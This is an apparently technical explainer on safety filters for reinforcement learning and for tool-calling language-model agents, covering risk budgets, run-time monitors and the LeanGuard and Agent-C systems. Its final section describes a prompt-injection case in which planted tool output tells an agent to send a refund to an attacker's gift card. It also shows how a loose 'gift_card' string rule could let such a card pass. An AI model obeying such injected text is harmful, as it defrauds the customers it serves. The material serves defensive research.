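In the coin example, an agent with a budget of 0.5 can assign 1 to state 1 and 0 to state 2, or the reverse, or 0.5 to each. For every safe policy, there is a division that allows it. This does not contradict the theorem of Heck and colleagues, because the agent announces before the coin toss how it will divide the risk. However, learning becomes more complicated because the agent has to choose budgets as well as actions.

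Budgets can also work without a model. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) trains a neural network to estimate the lowest expected cost from each state and uses this estimate in the filter. Its guarantee limits the expected total cost, which equals the crash probability if a crash has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0, and later costs are not discounted. The limit depends on the network's accuracy, so the guarantee is weaker than one based on a known model.

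A limit on the total risk does not restrict how the agent uses it. An agent allowed a 1 percent chance of crashing may deliberately drive off the cliff in one run out of a hundred. An engineer can rule out some behaviour of this kind by writing nested requirements, such as "with probability at least 0.99, visit only states from which the chance of never crashing is at least 0.9". Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli extend the method in *SC2* to a class of such formulas by keeping a separate number for each probability in the formula.

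### Learning the probabilities from samples

An engineer rarely knows the exact probability that a brake will fail. Tests give an estimate, and treating it as exact can make the filter too permissive. The Clopper–Pearson method instead uses the number of tests and failures to compute a range called a confidence interval. With 95 percent confidence, the range contains the true probability in at least 95 percent of repetitions of the whole test series.

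In each row of the table, 1 percent of the tests failed. The last column shows the crash probability from speed 3 with 3 free cells if the true failure rate is at the top of the range.

| Tests | Failures | 95% interval for the failure rate | Crash probability in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.03% to 5.4% | 15.5% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5% to 1.8% | 5.4% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 3.6% |

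*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* applies this idea to whole models. A robust MDP is an MDP in which each action has a set of possible probabilities instead of exact ones. The method has three steps:

1. Sample every action in every state of the model many times and compute an interval for each transition.
2. Compute the lowest violation probability achievable from each state if an adversary chooses the probabilities within the intervals.
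3. Use these values in the budget filter, again with the worst probabilities in the intervals.

If all the intervals contain the true values, the filter keeps the violation probability below p in the real environment. Each interval can be wrong, so the engineer has to divide the permitted probability of error among them. For 95 percent overall confidence in a model with 1,000 unknown transitions, each interval needs 99.995 percent confidence.

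Samples also cannot prove that a transition is impossible. If a brake passes 1,000 tests without a failure, the 95 percent confidence interval for its failure probability still extends to 0.37 percent. The method therefore requires either knowledge of which transitions are possible or a minimum probability for every possible transition. It also requires a simulator that can start from any state.

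The experiments used six tasks, an overall confidence of 95 percent, and between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state.

| Task | Requirement | Required probability | States in the filter's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | Use the fast mode at most 50 times | 50% | 1,040 |
| Media streaming, variant | Keep a danger level at 20 or below | 50% | 2,222 |
| Grid with bombs | Never enter a bomb cell | 50% | 225 |
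| Grid with bombs, variant | After a bomb, reach a medic within 10 steps and stay one more step | 99% | 4,950 |
| Pacman | Never meet the ghost | 95% | 4,624 |
| Slippery Pacman | Never meet the ghost, when 10% of moves go wrong | 50% | 4,624 |

In Pacman, the filter's model leaves out the coins, which can be arranged in up to 2²⁸ ways but do not affect safety.

The filters based on intervals met the required probability whenever they could be built. With few samples they were conservative and earned less reward, and for slippery Pacman none could be built from the smallest samples. With more samples, their rewards approached those of a filter built from the true probabilities. Filters based on single estimates often earned high rewards but frequently fell short of the required probability with small and moderate samples.

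Each measured safety rate came from 45 episodes, 15 from each of three training runs, which is too few to confirm a 99 percent requirement. An agent that avoids violations in only 95 percent of episodes would still get through all 45 without one about one time in ten. The main evidence that the interval filters are safe is the proof. The experiments are more useful for showing that single estimates fail and how much data the intervals need.

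Without a simulator, the engineer may have only a fixed set of recorded runs. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) computes intervals from such data with Hoeffding's inequality, which is simpler but gives wider ranges. After N samples, the margin on each side of the estimate is √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)), where δ is the permitted probability of error. For 1,000 brake tests and δ = 0.05, the margin is 4.3 percentage points, so the failure rate could be as high as 5.3 percent instead of 1.8. To keep the computation manageable, the paper's filter applies a threshold to each action and ignores past risk, so the total risk can exceed the threshold even when the intervals are correct.

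Brorholt and colleagues collect the data while the agent learns in the real environment. At the start, the intervals are so wide that nearly every action looks dangerous, and a strict filter would stop the agent from gathering the data that could show otherwise. In their experiments, the agent therefore ignores the filter in 5 percent of steps and picks any action at random, so the filter gives no guarantee during training.

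### Surely, with probability one, and with high confidence

Three kinds of guarantee sound similar but differ in what they allow.

**Surely** means that no trace of the model violates the requirement. This is the guarantee of the safety game.

A requirement holds **with probability one** if the traces that violate it have a total probability of zero, even though such traces may exist. Suppose the vehicle is on an endless road without a cliff, moves at speed 1, and brakes at every step. The probability that the brake fails n times in a row is 0.01ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so the vehicle eventually stops with probability one. It does not surely stop, because the trace in which the brake fails forever is possible.

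For safety properties in a finite model, the two guarantees are the same, because any violation that can happen has a positive probability. Requiring "never crash" with probability one therefore does not help the cliff vehicle, which still has to stay in place.

A guarantee that holds "with probability at least 1 − p, at confidence 1 − δ" involves two separate sources of chance. The first is the vehicle's run, which may end in a crash with probability up to p even if all the engineer's assumptions are correct. The second is the data, which may be misleading with probability up to δ. If the intervals estimated from the data miss the true values, the limit p may be wrong for every later run, and more runs will not average out the error.

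For p = 1 percent and δ = 5 percent, the chance of a crash from either source in a single run is at most 6 percent. Reducing p alone can't bring this bound below 5 percent. The engineer also needs a smaller δ, which requires more data or wider intervals. These figures depend on the brake behaving in use as it did in the tests, which has to be checked on the running system.

### Noise without an upper limit

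Engineers often model wind and sensor errors with a normal distribution, which has no largest value. A worst-case filter cannot handle such noise, because some gust is always strong enough to cause a crash. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues, 2026) names this as a main drawback of worst-case methods.

One solution is to ignore very large gusts and add their probability to the risk. A normally distributed gust exceeds four standard deviations with a probability of about 0.006 percent. Over 10,000 steps, the chance of at least one such gust is 47 percent, which is far too high. With a cutoff of six standard deviations, the chance is only 0.002 percent, but the worst-case filter then has to keep enough distance to withstand gusts of that size.

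A stochastic barrier function gives a bound without a cut-off. It assigns a number B(x) to each state x and meets three conditions:

1. B is never negative, and it is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
2. At the start, B is at most η.
3. From every safe state, each permitted action gives an expected next value of at most B(x) + c.

The probability of reaching an unsafe state within H steps is then at most η + cH. This follows from considering each run only up to its first unsafe state, with B held fixed from then on. The expected value of B starts at no more than η and rises by at most c per step, so after H steps it is at most η + cH. B is at least 1 at the end of every run that became unsafe and is never negative, so its expected value is at least the probability of becoming unsafe.

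Suppose a drone hovers in the middle of a shaft, 1 metre from the wall on either side. At each step the controller halves its distance x from the centre, and a gust then moves it by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. With B = x², the expected next value is x²/4 + 0.0001, so c = 0.0001. Over 10,000 steps, the bound on the probability of hitting a wall is 100 percent, which is useless. With B = x⁴, a similar calculation gives c = 3.6 × 10⁻⁸, and the bound falls to 0.036 percent. Only B has changed, so a poor bound may only mean that the engineer should try another function.

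If c = 0, the values of B along a run form a supermartingale, a random sequence whose expected next value is never higher than its current one. The bound η then holds for any number of steps. The cliff vehicle's crash probability under constant braking and the risk budget are both supermartingales.

The hovering drone cannot have such a bound below 100 percent. Wherever it is, the next gust has at least some small, fixed probability of throwing it into a wall, so over an unlimited number of steps a collision is certain. Fontanari and colleagues note that the probability of eventual failure may then be one across much of the state space, which makes it useless for comparing states. Engineers therefore usually state these bounds for a fixed number of steps, such as the length of one flight. A bound without a time limit is possible if the danger ends or fades, as it does when the cliff vehicle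 stops or the drone lands.

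## Test the proof's assumptions on the running system

A vehicle whose filter has a valid proof can still drive off the cliff if the road is wet or if a maintenance program sends commands straight to the motor. The theorem remains true in both cases because it covers only runs that meet its assumptions. The table lists five assumptions that such a proof can rest on.

| Assumption | How a failure shows | How to test it |
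|---|---|---|
| The model covers the real behaviour. | The system makes a step that the model does not allow. | Compare observed steps with the model, first on recorded runs and then during operation. |
| The labelling is right. | A violation happens, but the recorded trace contains none. | Compare the labels with independent measurements, especially near thresholds. |
| Observations are timely. | The filter's decisions fit an earlier state. | Put a time on every reading, delay some on purpose, and check that the filter switches to its fallback. |
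| Every action passes through the filter. | The motor or valve carries out a command that is missing from the filter's log. | Send a forbidden command by every available route and compare the two logs. |
| The code matches the proved filter. | The code permits an action that the proved rule blocks. | Run the code and the rule on the same inputs. |

An engineer can largely settle the last two before deployment. For the cliff filter with 100 distances, a script can try every combination of distance, speed and action. Continuous filters need tests close to the boundary, where rounding can change the filter's decision. For example, the sampled braking test requires 11.414 metres before a vehicle at 10 m/s may accelerate. Code that rounds this down to 11.41 permits acceleration at 11.412 metres, which is less than the proof requires.

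The proofs use real numbers with unlimited precision, which a processor cannot handle in a reasonable time. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* describes the VeriPhy tool chain, which turns a model proved in KeYmaera X into machine code and proves each stage of the translation correct. This removes most of the doubt about the code, but it doesn't test whether the model's assumptions hold on the road.

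Control engineers specify a system's operational design domain, the conditions under which they expect it to be safe. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) gives the example of aircraft collision avoidance, where the domain limits the thrust and angle of attack that each aircraft can use. Specifying these conditions is useful only if someone checks whether the system still meets them.

### When the environment leaves the model

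In the safety game of Alshiekh and colleagues, the filter wins if the environment behaves in a way the model does not allow. If the filter lost in that case, the environment could always win by violating the model, and the game could not produce a filter.

The drawback is that the filter permits every action once the system departs from the model. Suppose the water tank holds 50 litres, the valve is open, and a faulty pump delivers 3 litres in a second while nothing flows out. The level rises to 53 litres, although the model allows at most 52. From then on, the agent can leave the valve open until the tank overflows, and the theorem still holds.

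The construction does not report this event. But the filter already tracks the state, so an engineer can easily make it raise an alarm and hand over to a fallback.

The fallback may have to break one rule to keep another. If the valve opens at 93 litres, the faulty pump brings the level to 96 after one second. Keeping the valve open for the required three seconds would bring it to 102, so the fallback has to close the valve early. An engineer who considers overflow worse than valve wear can program the early closure in advance.

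A departure from the model also goes undetected if the observations still fit the model. If the pump delivers 3 litres and 1 litre flows out in the same second, the level rises by 2 litres, which is normal. The fault stays hidden until less water flows out.

### Monitors derived from the proof

ModelPlex, the KeYmaera X component that extracts a test for the agent's actions from a proved model, can also produce a test for the environment. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on self-driving cars, explains how these tests connect the proof to the real system. The offline proof shows that every state the model can reach from a permitted start is safe. At run time, the monitor checks whether the model can get from one measured state to the next. If it can, the safety proof covers the later state too.

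For the braking vehicle, let d and v be the distance and speed at one reading, and d⁺ and v⁺ those at the next. The model allows the step if some duration t between 0 and T satisfies v⁺ = v − bt and d⁺ = d − vt + bt²/2. Searching for t while driving would take time, so ModelPlex eliminates it beforehand. What remains is simple arithmetic:

d − d⁺ = (v² − (v⁺)²)/(2b), with v⁺ ≥ 0 and v − bT ≤ v⁺ ≤ v.

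Suppose the model assumes a braking deceleration of b = 5 m/s², but a wet road limits it to 3 m/s². After braking from 10 m/s for 0.1 seconds, the vehicle has travelled 0.985 metres and slowed to 9.7 m/s. According to the formula, slowing to 9.7 m/s should take only 0.591 metres, so the monitor raises an alarm after one step.

An alarm means that the proof no longer applies to the running system, but the system may still be safe. The overview of KeYmaera X gives the example of a bouncing ball that must never rise above the height from which it fell. The proof assumes that the ball loses no speed when it bounces. A real ball does lose speed, so it triggers the alarm, even though losing speed makes it rise less and the requirement still holds. The remedy here is a model that allows for the loss of speed.

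### What a fallback can still guarantee

The guarantee after an alarm depends on whether the agent or the environment caused the alarm. If the agent proposes a forbidden action, the filter can replace it before it takes effect. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, prove that the invariant then still holds, provided the motion that follows obeys the model.

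If the environment caused the alarm, the system has already departed from the model, because the monitor can detect a departure only at the end of a step. Mitsch and Platzer prove that the fallback would have preserved the invariant if it had taken over at the start of that step and the motion had then followed the model. After that step, the fallback is guaranteed to preserve the invariant only if the new state still satisfies it and the model is accurate from then on. The second condition is doubtful, since the model has just failed.

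The cliff filter for dry roads shows both outcomes on ice:

- **Too late:** After a slide from (3,2) to (0,2), the alarm is immediate, but no action can prevent the crash.
- **In time:** At (6,3) the vehicle brakes, and a slide takes it to (3,2) instead of (4,2). This state is in the safe set for icy roads, which requires only 2 free cells at speed 2, so braking still works even if the vehicle keeps sliding.

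The fallback is therefore more useful if the engineer proves it for a more pessimistic model than the one behind the everyday filter. The engineer can also test the model's assumptions early, while the system can still respond safely. If a vehicle needs 16.7 metres to stop but first brakes 11 metres from the edge, it will go over. A short brake test 40 metres from the edge would reveal the long stopping distance while the vehicle still has room to stop.

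### Late and inexact readings

A filter can compensate for delay and measurement error if both have known limits. Suppose a vehicle travels at a steady 10 m/s, and its position reading is 0.2 seconds old and may be wrong by up to 0.5 metres. The vehicle has moved 10 × 0.2 = 2 metres since the reading, so it may be 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 metres closer to the edge than the reading indicates. It must actually be at least 11 metres from the edge to hold its speed, so the filter may let it do so only if the measured distance is at least 11 + 2.5 = 13.5 metres.

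This margin is too small if the vehicle was accelerating and its speed reading is also late. At 2 m/s², the vehicle covers 2.04 metres in 0.2 seconds and reaches 10.4 m/s, which lengthens its braking distance. The margin has to be 3.4 metres. The filter can use a smaller margin if it remembers its recent commands and calculates the current speed from them.

In a model where each action has only one possible result, the filter can remove the effect of delay completely by remembering commands. With several possible results, it has to consider every state the system could be in. Suppose the last reading on the icy road was (7,2) and the vehicle has held its speed for one step since then. It is now at (5,2) or, if it slid, at (4,2). Holding its speed again would be safe from (5,2) but not from (4,2), so the filter has to make it brake. In larger systems, there may be no action that is safe in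 every possible state, even if each state has safe actions of its own. To rule this out, the engineer has to include the delay in the model before computing the filter.

Run-time monitors must also allow for measurement error, or every inexact reading would trigger an alarm. Mitsch and Platzer's monitors accept a step if some pair of true values close to the readings fits the model. The proof still applies only if the controller chooses actions that are safe for every true value within the error range.

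A monitor that compares only consecutive readings can miss a slow drift. In one of Mitsch and Platzer's examples, an aircraft measures the constant speed of another aircraft with an error of up to 0.1, so two readings of the same speed can differ by up to 0.2. If the sensor returns 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, each consecutive pair is acceptable, but no single speed is consistent with all four readings.

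| Reading | Speeds consistent with this reading | Speeds consistent with all readings so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.6 only |
| 0.8 | 0.7 to 0.9 | none |

Their second monitor keeps the range in the last column and raises an alarm at the fourth reading. It stores only the two ends of the range, so its memory use does not grow with the length of the run.

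In simulations with exact sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly, including steps with disturbed actuators. With sensor error, they were less accurate. In the water-tank simulation, 6 percent of the steps that passed without an alarm were departures from the model. In a train simulation, the monitors missed no departures, but about 2 percent of normal steps caused a false alarm. The monitors can miss departures smaller than the measurement error, so the controller's safety margin has to be at least as large as that error.

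### Learned perception

These margins require a known maximum error. A distance sensor's manufacturer may be able to specify one, but a neural network that finds obstacles in images has no maximum error, because it can miss a chair altogether.

In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) replace the fixed limit with a statistical one. Their four-legged robot uses a pre-trained network that draws boxes around obstacles. They collect about 400 sample rooms with known obstacles and determine how much the boxes in each room must grow to cover every obstacle completely. They then use conformal prediction, the technique that calibrated the translations from English to LTL, to calculate an enlargement that is sufficient in a chosen share of new rooms.

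Enlarging the boxes changes the robot's path, so the calibration has to account for new viewing angles, from which the network may perform worse. Dixit and colleagues therefore use the worst error from any viewpoint in each room. In practice, they check a fixed set of viewpoints and restrict the planner to the same set. For a target of 85 percent, this requires enlarging the boxes by 0.73 metres on each side, compared with only 0.02 metres when the error is averaged over viewpoints.

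The team tested both versions with a real robot in 30 arrangements of chairs. With the worst-case enlargement, the robot was safe in 90 percent of trials. With the averaged enlargement, it missed part of an obstacle in every trial and hit a chair in half of them. The larger boxes did not make the robot's routes much longer, because the robot combined views as it moved, and any space that one view showed to be free stayed free on its map.

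Thirty trials are too few to confirm the 85 percent target. With 27 safe trials out of 30, a 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 73 to 98 percent. The theorem is stronger evidence, but it assumes that obstacles do not move and that new rooms resemble the calibration rooms. Even if both assumptions hold, 85 percent is a modest guarantee. If a robot visits ten independent rooms with the maximum permitted 15 percent risk of failure in each, the chance of at least one failure is about 80 percent.

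### Environments without a model

When nobody can write down a model, the method of Waga and colleagues learns one while the agent trains. It records sequences of actions and observations, and merges two situations into one state if long enough sequences from both have the same results. If driving straight ahead caused a crash in one situation, the filter can block it in a similar situation where the agent has not yet tried it.

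At first the learned model is almost empty. A standard filter would block every untried action, because the model contains no safe result for it, and the agent could never learn. Waga and colleagues therefore treat untried actions as safe. This violates the usual requirement that a model include everything that could happen, so the filter cannot prevent the first accident of each kind.

The filter can still prevent many later violations. In a car-racing task, it reduced the number of training episodes in which the car spun out of control by about 77 percent. In a grid world with another robot moving at random, unwanted episodes fell by only 20 percent, from about 7,000 to 5,600. The final controller in the grid world was also less safe, avoiding violations in 73 percent of test episodes, compared with 80 percent after training without a filter. Waga and colleagues suggest that merging situations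 may have blocked some useful exploration.

The filter provably guarantees safety once the learned model covers all the real system's behaviour, but the agent cannot tell when it does. For a system that can cause serious harm, the method is a way to reduce accidents in a simulator before someone builds a proper model.

### Filters that narrow their assumptions while running

An engineer may know a system's equations but not the values of all their parameters. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) prove a filter safe for every value of the unknown parameters within certain bounds, then tighten those bounds at run time.

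One of their examples is a train that must stop before a certain point. If the controller commands an acceleration u, the real acceleration is θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown constants. The controller knows only that θ is at least some lower bound θ_low and φ at most some upper bound φ_high. If the strongest braking command is −B, the train is certain to brake at a rate of at least

θ_low · B − φ_high.

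Suppose B = 5 and the initial bounds are θ_low = 0.6 and φ_high = 0.5. The guaranteed braking rate is 2.5 m/s², so the filter has to reserve 20 metres to stop from 10 m/s. If measurements tighten the bounds to 0.9 and 0.1, the rate rises to 4.4 m/s² and the reserve falls to 11.4 metres.

The engineer proves the usual obligations for all values of the bounds at once, in the same logic that KeYmaera X uses. The engineer also proves that tightening the bounds never makes a state that satisfied the invariant violate it. Otherwise, the train could become unsafe when new information tightens the bounds. Since the engineer completes these proofs beforehand, the running system only has to insert the current bounds into a formula.

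Measurements are noisy, so each new bound has a small probability of being wrong. The filter keeps the sum of these probabilities within a fixed limit, for example one in a million for the whole run. Suppose the noise in an acceleration reading is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s², and the filter uses a tenth of the limit on one update. A bound based on a single reading then needs a margin of 0.52 m/s², while one based on the average of 25 readings needs 0.10 m/s². When the sum reaches the limit, the filter stops updating the bounds and continues to use the current ones.

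The agent can decide when to use the budget and how to weight the readings, but it must do so without seeing their values. Otherwise it could take many readings and keep only the most favourable ones. The filter also never uses a reading in more than one control cycle, since earlier readings may have influenced where the train went next.

The theorem is that the whole run is safe with a probability of at least one minus the budget, provided the environment is compatible with the specification. Feng and colleagues define this with two main conditions:

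1. Whenever the assumptions, bounds and invariant hold and the controller takes a permitted action, the real system's next state is one that the equations allow for the true values of the unknowns.
2. The measurements follow the stated formula and noise distribution.

The learning procedure relies on these conditions but does not test them. If the sensor always reads 0.3 m/s² too high, averaging more readings narrows the filter's bounds around a wrong value. If the brakes overheat and θ falls during the run, the filter keeps the old lower bound, because it only tightens its bounds. A separate run-time monitor could detect the overheating the same way it detected the wet road. Detecting the sensor error requires an independent measurement.

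The method can handle unknowns that vary with position if the engineer can bound how fast they vary. In another example, the train runs on a track of unknown slope. Measuring the slope gives a good bound at that location, and the bound loosens as the train moves away, at a rate proportional to its speed.

A filter can also keep several complete models, permit only the actions that are safe in all of them, and discard any model that an observation contradicts. This works well if the models make conflicting predictions. For instance, a single braking step can show whether the brakes deliver 3 or 5 m/s². It doesn't help a vehicle that is unsure whether the road is icy if the icy model only adds the possibility of a slide. A slide would rule out the dry model, but any number of steps without one would be consistent with both.

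### The dispute over Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes extending this kind of proof to advanced AI in general. It calls for three components: a world model that describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. These correspond to the model, formula and proof for a filter. The difference is the scale of the model, which might have to cover economies or human biology instead of a road and a pair of brakes.

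Critics doubt that anyone can build such a model. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof about the physical world is at best a proof about a rough approximation of it. The threats that worry people most, such as engineered diseases, involve systems like the human body, which nobody can model in enough detail to prove that a given intervention is harmless.

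Some researchers who build verified systems make a related point about their own work. The overview of KeYmaera X observes that renaming a bouncing-ball proof file to "car" would not make any car safer. Hobbs and colleagues write that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system deviates significantly from it. Neither source rejects proofs for this reason. One way to address the problem is to check at run time that the system still matches the model, and another is to build uncertainty into the model.

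Supporters of the 2024 proposal give similar answers. In a 2025 reply to its critics, Nora Ammann stressed that the guarantees are relative to the world model and were never meant to be certainties about reality. A model can be useful even if it makes conservative assumptions where knowledge is poor and covers only one application. Supporters also expect AI systems to do much of the model building and checking, which would make larger models practical.

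Too much caution makes a system less useful, though, especially when the model includes people. Bajcsy and Fisac note that, without good models of human behaviour, the safest choice has been to make rigidly pessimistic assumptions, which often make systems too cautious even in ordinary situations. They propose filters that use generative AI to predict how people will respond. In one example, a child asks a chatbot for help with preparing food. After seemingly harmless advice to use a bowl, the child might put a metal one in the microwave, so the filter changes the advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl. An open problem is how to make such predictions pessimistic enough for a safety guarantee without blocking most useful advice.

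The critics' argument is strongest where a mistake in the model would show up only after the harm. A vehicle's monitor can detect weak brakes within a tenth of a second, and a cautious enough filter leaves room to stop. If a model wrongly classifies a new molecule as harmless, the first sign of the error may be a sick patient, and there may be no safe fallback. The proposal therefore looks more promising for power grids or factories than for open-ended biological research, because engineers can quickly measure when a grid or factory departs from the model and already have safe states to return it to.

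## Apply the procedure to language-model agents that call tools

A language-model agent acts by calling software tools, for example to look up an order, issue a refund or send an email. Each call is an action, so a run of the agent produces a trace, and a filter can check every call before the tool runs.

Much of the procedure is easier for agents that call tools. A blocked call usually has no effect, so the filter only needs to check whether the proposed call would break a rule now, without planning ahead as a vehicle's filter must. Blocking can still harm the user. If a filter lets an agent cancel a flight and then blocks the booking of its replacement, the customer is left without a flight even though no rule was broken.

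Labelling is the hard part. The labels must correctly record who the customer is, how they paid and what they have agreed to, because a mistake in any of these facts can let a forbidden call through the filter.

### Three policies as formulas

Rules about tool calls are often easiest to write with operators that refer to earlier steps in the trace. O φ ("once") holds at a step if φ holds at that step or held at an earlier one. A filter can evaluate such a formula immediately because the formula depends only on the current and earlier steps.

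| Policy | Formula | What the filter must remember |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticate before reading order o | G(read_o → O auth_o) | Whether the owner of o has authenticated |
| Refund only to the original payment method or a gift card | G(refund → (original ∨ giftcard)) | Nothing |
| Send nothing after the user revokes access | G(send → ¬O revoke) | Whether the user has revoked access |

Each order needs its own propositions, just as each route does in the travel-booking example, so auth_o means that the owner of order o authenticates at this step. The first formula is equivalent to ¬read_o W auth_o, and the third to G(revoke → G ¬send). All three are safety properties, so a filter that blocks calls can enforce them.

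The third formula is too strict if the user can restore access later. We can fix it with the operator S ("since"), where φ S ψ holds if ψ held at some step and φ has held at every step after it up to now. The rule becomes G(send → (¬revoke S grant)), so the agent may send only if the user has granted access and has not revoked it since.

### One call through LeanGuard

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, describe a filter whose rules are programs in Lean. In their example, a customer of an online shop wants to exchange an item. One of the agent's tools returns text that an attacker has planted, a technique called prompt injection. The text tells the agent to put the price difference on the attacker's gift card and claims that the customer has already agreed. The agent proposes the exchange with that card, and LeanGuard handles the call as follows:

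1. An adapter, a program that connects LeanGuard to the shop's database, looks up the facts the rules need, such as who owns the order. Text in tool outputs never counts as evidence, so the planted claim has no effect.
2. LeanGuard evaluates the rules and denies the call, because the customer has not confirmed this exchange and the card is not on their account.
3. The agent receives the names of the failed rules and a hint to ask the customer.
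4. The customer confirms on a trusted screen. The confirmation works once, for one exact call and one state of the database.
5. The agent proposes the call again, and LeanGuard permits it. LeanGuard records the call before the tool runs. If the connection then fails and nobody knows whether the exchange went through, the agent cannot simply repeat it.

The rules come in three kinds, and LeanGuard permits a call exactly when

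(some permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition holds) ∧ (no evaluation error occurred).

The last condition makes the evaluation fail-closed: missing information leads to a denial. Suppose a rule requires that an order is not cancelled, and the database returns no status. LeanGuard records an error and denies the call. An evaluator that treated "cancelled" as false would evaluate "not cancelled" as true and permit the call.

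Rules can use the operators "previous", "once" and "since", and can limit them to a time window or to events about one customer or order. The Lean proof shows that the program evaluates these operators according to their mathematical meaning. The proof works by reversing the history. If the customer authenticated and the agent then looked up the order, the reversed history is "look up, authenticate". "Once authenticated" on the original history becomes F authenticated on the reversed one, "previous" becomes X, and "since" becomes U.

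Sankar and colleagues prove that, for every formula and every history, the evaluator returns true exactly when the reversed trace satisfies the translated formula. They extend the proof to the complete decision, including the error condition. Lean checks the proof when the engineer builds the policy, so it adds no delay to tool calls. The proof does not cover the adapter or the step that turns a conversation into a record of consent.

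### Repairing a denied call

Because the rules are Lean programs, Lean can also search for a similar call that the rules permit. If an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent proposes to spend 70 more, the search can return a call that spends 40, provided the task allows a smaller amount. The search tries up to 32 edits and returns an edited call only with a proof that the rules permit it.

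Sankar and colleagues ran this search on 1,613 recorded denials. Changing the arguments could have fixed 252 of them. The others needed something else, such as an earlier step or the customer's approval. The search found a proved repair for 88, in a median time of two milliseconds per denial. Of these repairs, 64 redirected a refund to the original payment method.

The agents never received these repairs, so the repairs' effect on real tasks is unknown. A repair can also satisfy the policy without being what the customer wants. In 22 cases the agent later made the repaired call itself, and it completed the task in 16 of them.

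### What LeanGuard's results show

The tests used five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. For τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, Sankar and colleagues turned the written policies for a shop, an airline and a telecoms company into 45 rules. The tests also used DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents. Its direct attacks put the malicious request in the user's prompt, and its indirect attacks hide the request in data the agent reads.

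| Measure | Without LeanGuard | With LeanGuard and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls executed on τ²-bench | at least 33 | 0 |
| Tasks completed on τ²-bench | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| Direct attacks that succeed on DTap | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Indirect attacks that succeed on DTap | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Harmless tasks completed on DTap | 53.1% | 12.5% |

The first figure is a minimum because a replay of old runs cannot check whether the customer consented.

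Much of the protection on DTap came from a strict policy that let the agents read data but not change anything, so they completed no harmless tasks in travel, finance and law. About half of the harmless tasks that LeanGuard stopped the agents from completing were medical ones in which it blocked the patient's registration. The telecoms results are more encouraging, because harmless tasks there rarely need to change anything. The agents completed 75 percent of those tasks both with and without LeanGuard, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 percent with it.

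The table shows zero forbidden calls for LeanGuard because LeanGuard runs only the calls its policy permits, and the count uses the same policy. A filter whose policy permitted everything would also score zero under that policy. The zero is a useful check that the software works, but it is not evidence that the policy is adequate.

For a more independent measure, Sankar and colleagues used a language model to judge whether the executed calls broke the original English policy. It flagged 9.7 percent of runs without LeanGuard and 6.5 percent with it, a much smaller improvement than the drop from 33 to zero.

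The judge was one of the tested models, and it made mistakes too. It flagged 97 calls that LeanGuard had permitted. For 60 of these, LeanGuard had a relevant rule, but their results differed on whether the customer had consented or on other facts. In 18 cases the judge flagged the agent for switching on roaming, although the simulator had reported that the phone was abroad. Another 34 calls fell outside the Lean policy's rules, which don't cover matters such as when to transfer a customer to a human.

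A filter on tool calls also cannot stop harm in the agent's replies. In customer-service and travel tasks where the attack needed only text, the attack success rate fell from 41.0 to 30.2 percent. Across DTap, 289 attacks still succeeded with LeanGuard, though it had not permitted a call that changed anything in any of them. The harm came from replies that gave, for example, a wrong bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis.

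### Agent-C checks calls while the model writes them

A different design prevents the language model from finishing a forbidden call. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which reads each call as the model generates it. When the call is complete, an SMT solver checks whether adding it to the trace so far would produce a bad prefix, meaning one that cannot be continued in any way that satisfies the policy.

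If the call fails the test, Agent-C discards the text back to the tool's name and lets the model continue from there. This requires access to the model's probabilities for the next piece of text, so for models available only through a company's servers, Agent-C requests a whole new call instead. If the attempts run out, the agent receives an error message.

Agent-C also accepts rules such as "after opening a file, close it". Such a rule has no bad prefixes, so the solver cannot reject any call because of it. Agent-C checks the rule when the agent tries to stop, and ends the run with an error if the file is still open. The theorem that complete runs comply with the policy applies only to runs that end without this error.

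The tests used an earlier version of the same customer-service benchmark, with 17 adversarial tasks each for the shop and the airline. With Agent-C, every model complied with the encoded policies in every run. The table shows the results for the shop.

| Model | Harmful tasks carried out, without and with Agent-C | Harmless tasks completed within the policy, without and with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
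| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.4% → 0% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| GPT-5 | 3.9% → 0% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.7% → 0% | 25.5% → 53.3% |

In the last column, a task counts as failed if the agent broke the policy during it, which explains part of the gain. With Qwen3-32B, harmless tasks took 44 percent longer.

As with LeanGuard, full compliance means only that the agent follows the encoded rules, and the encoded refund rule is looser than the shop's policy. The policy allows refunds to the original payment method or "an existing gift card". Agent-C's formula accepts any payment method whose name contains the text "gift_card". An attacker's gift card would pass this test, so the customer is protected only if the refund tool itself checks who owns the card.

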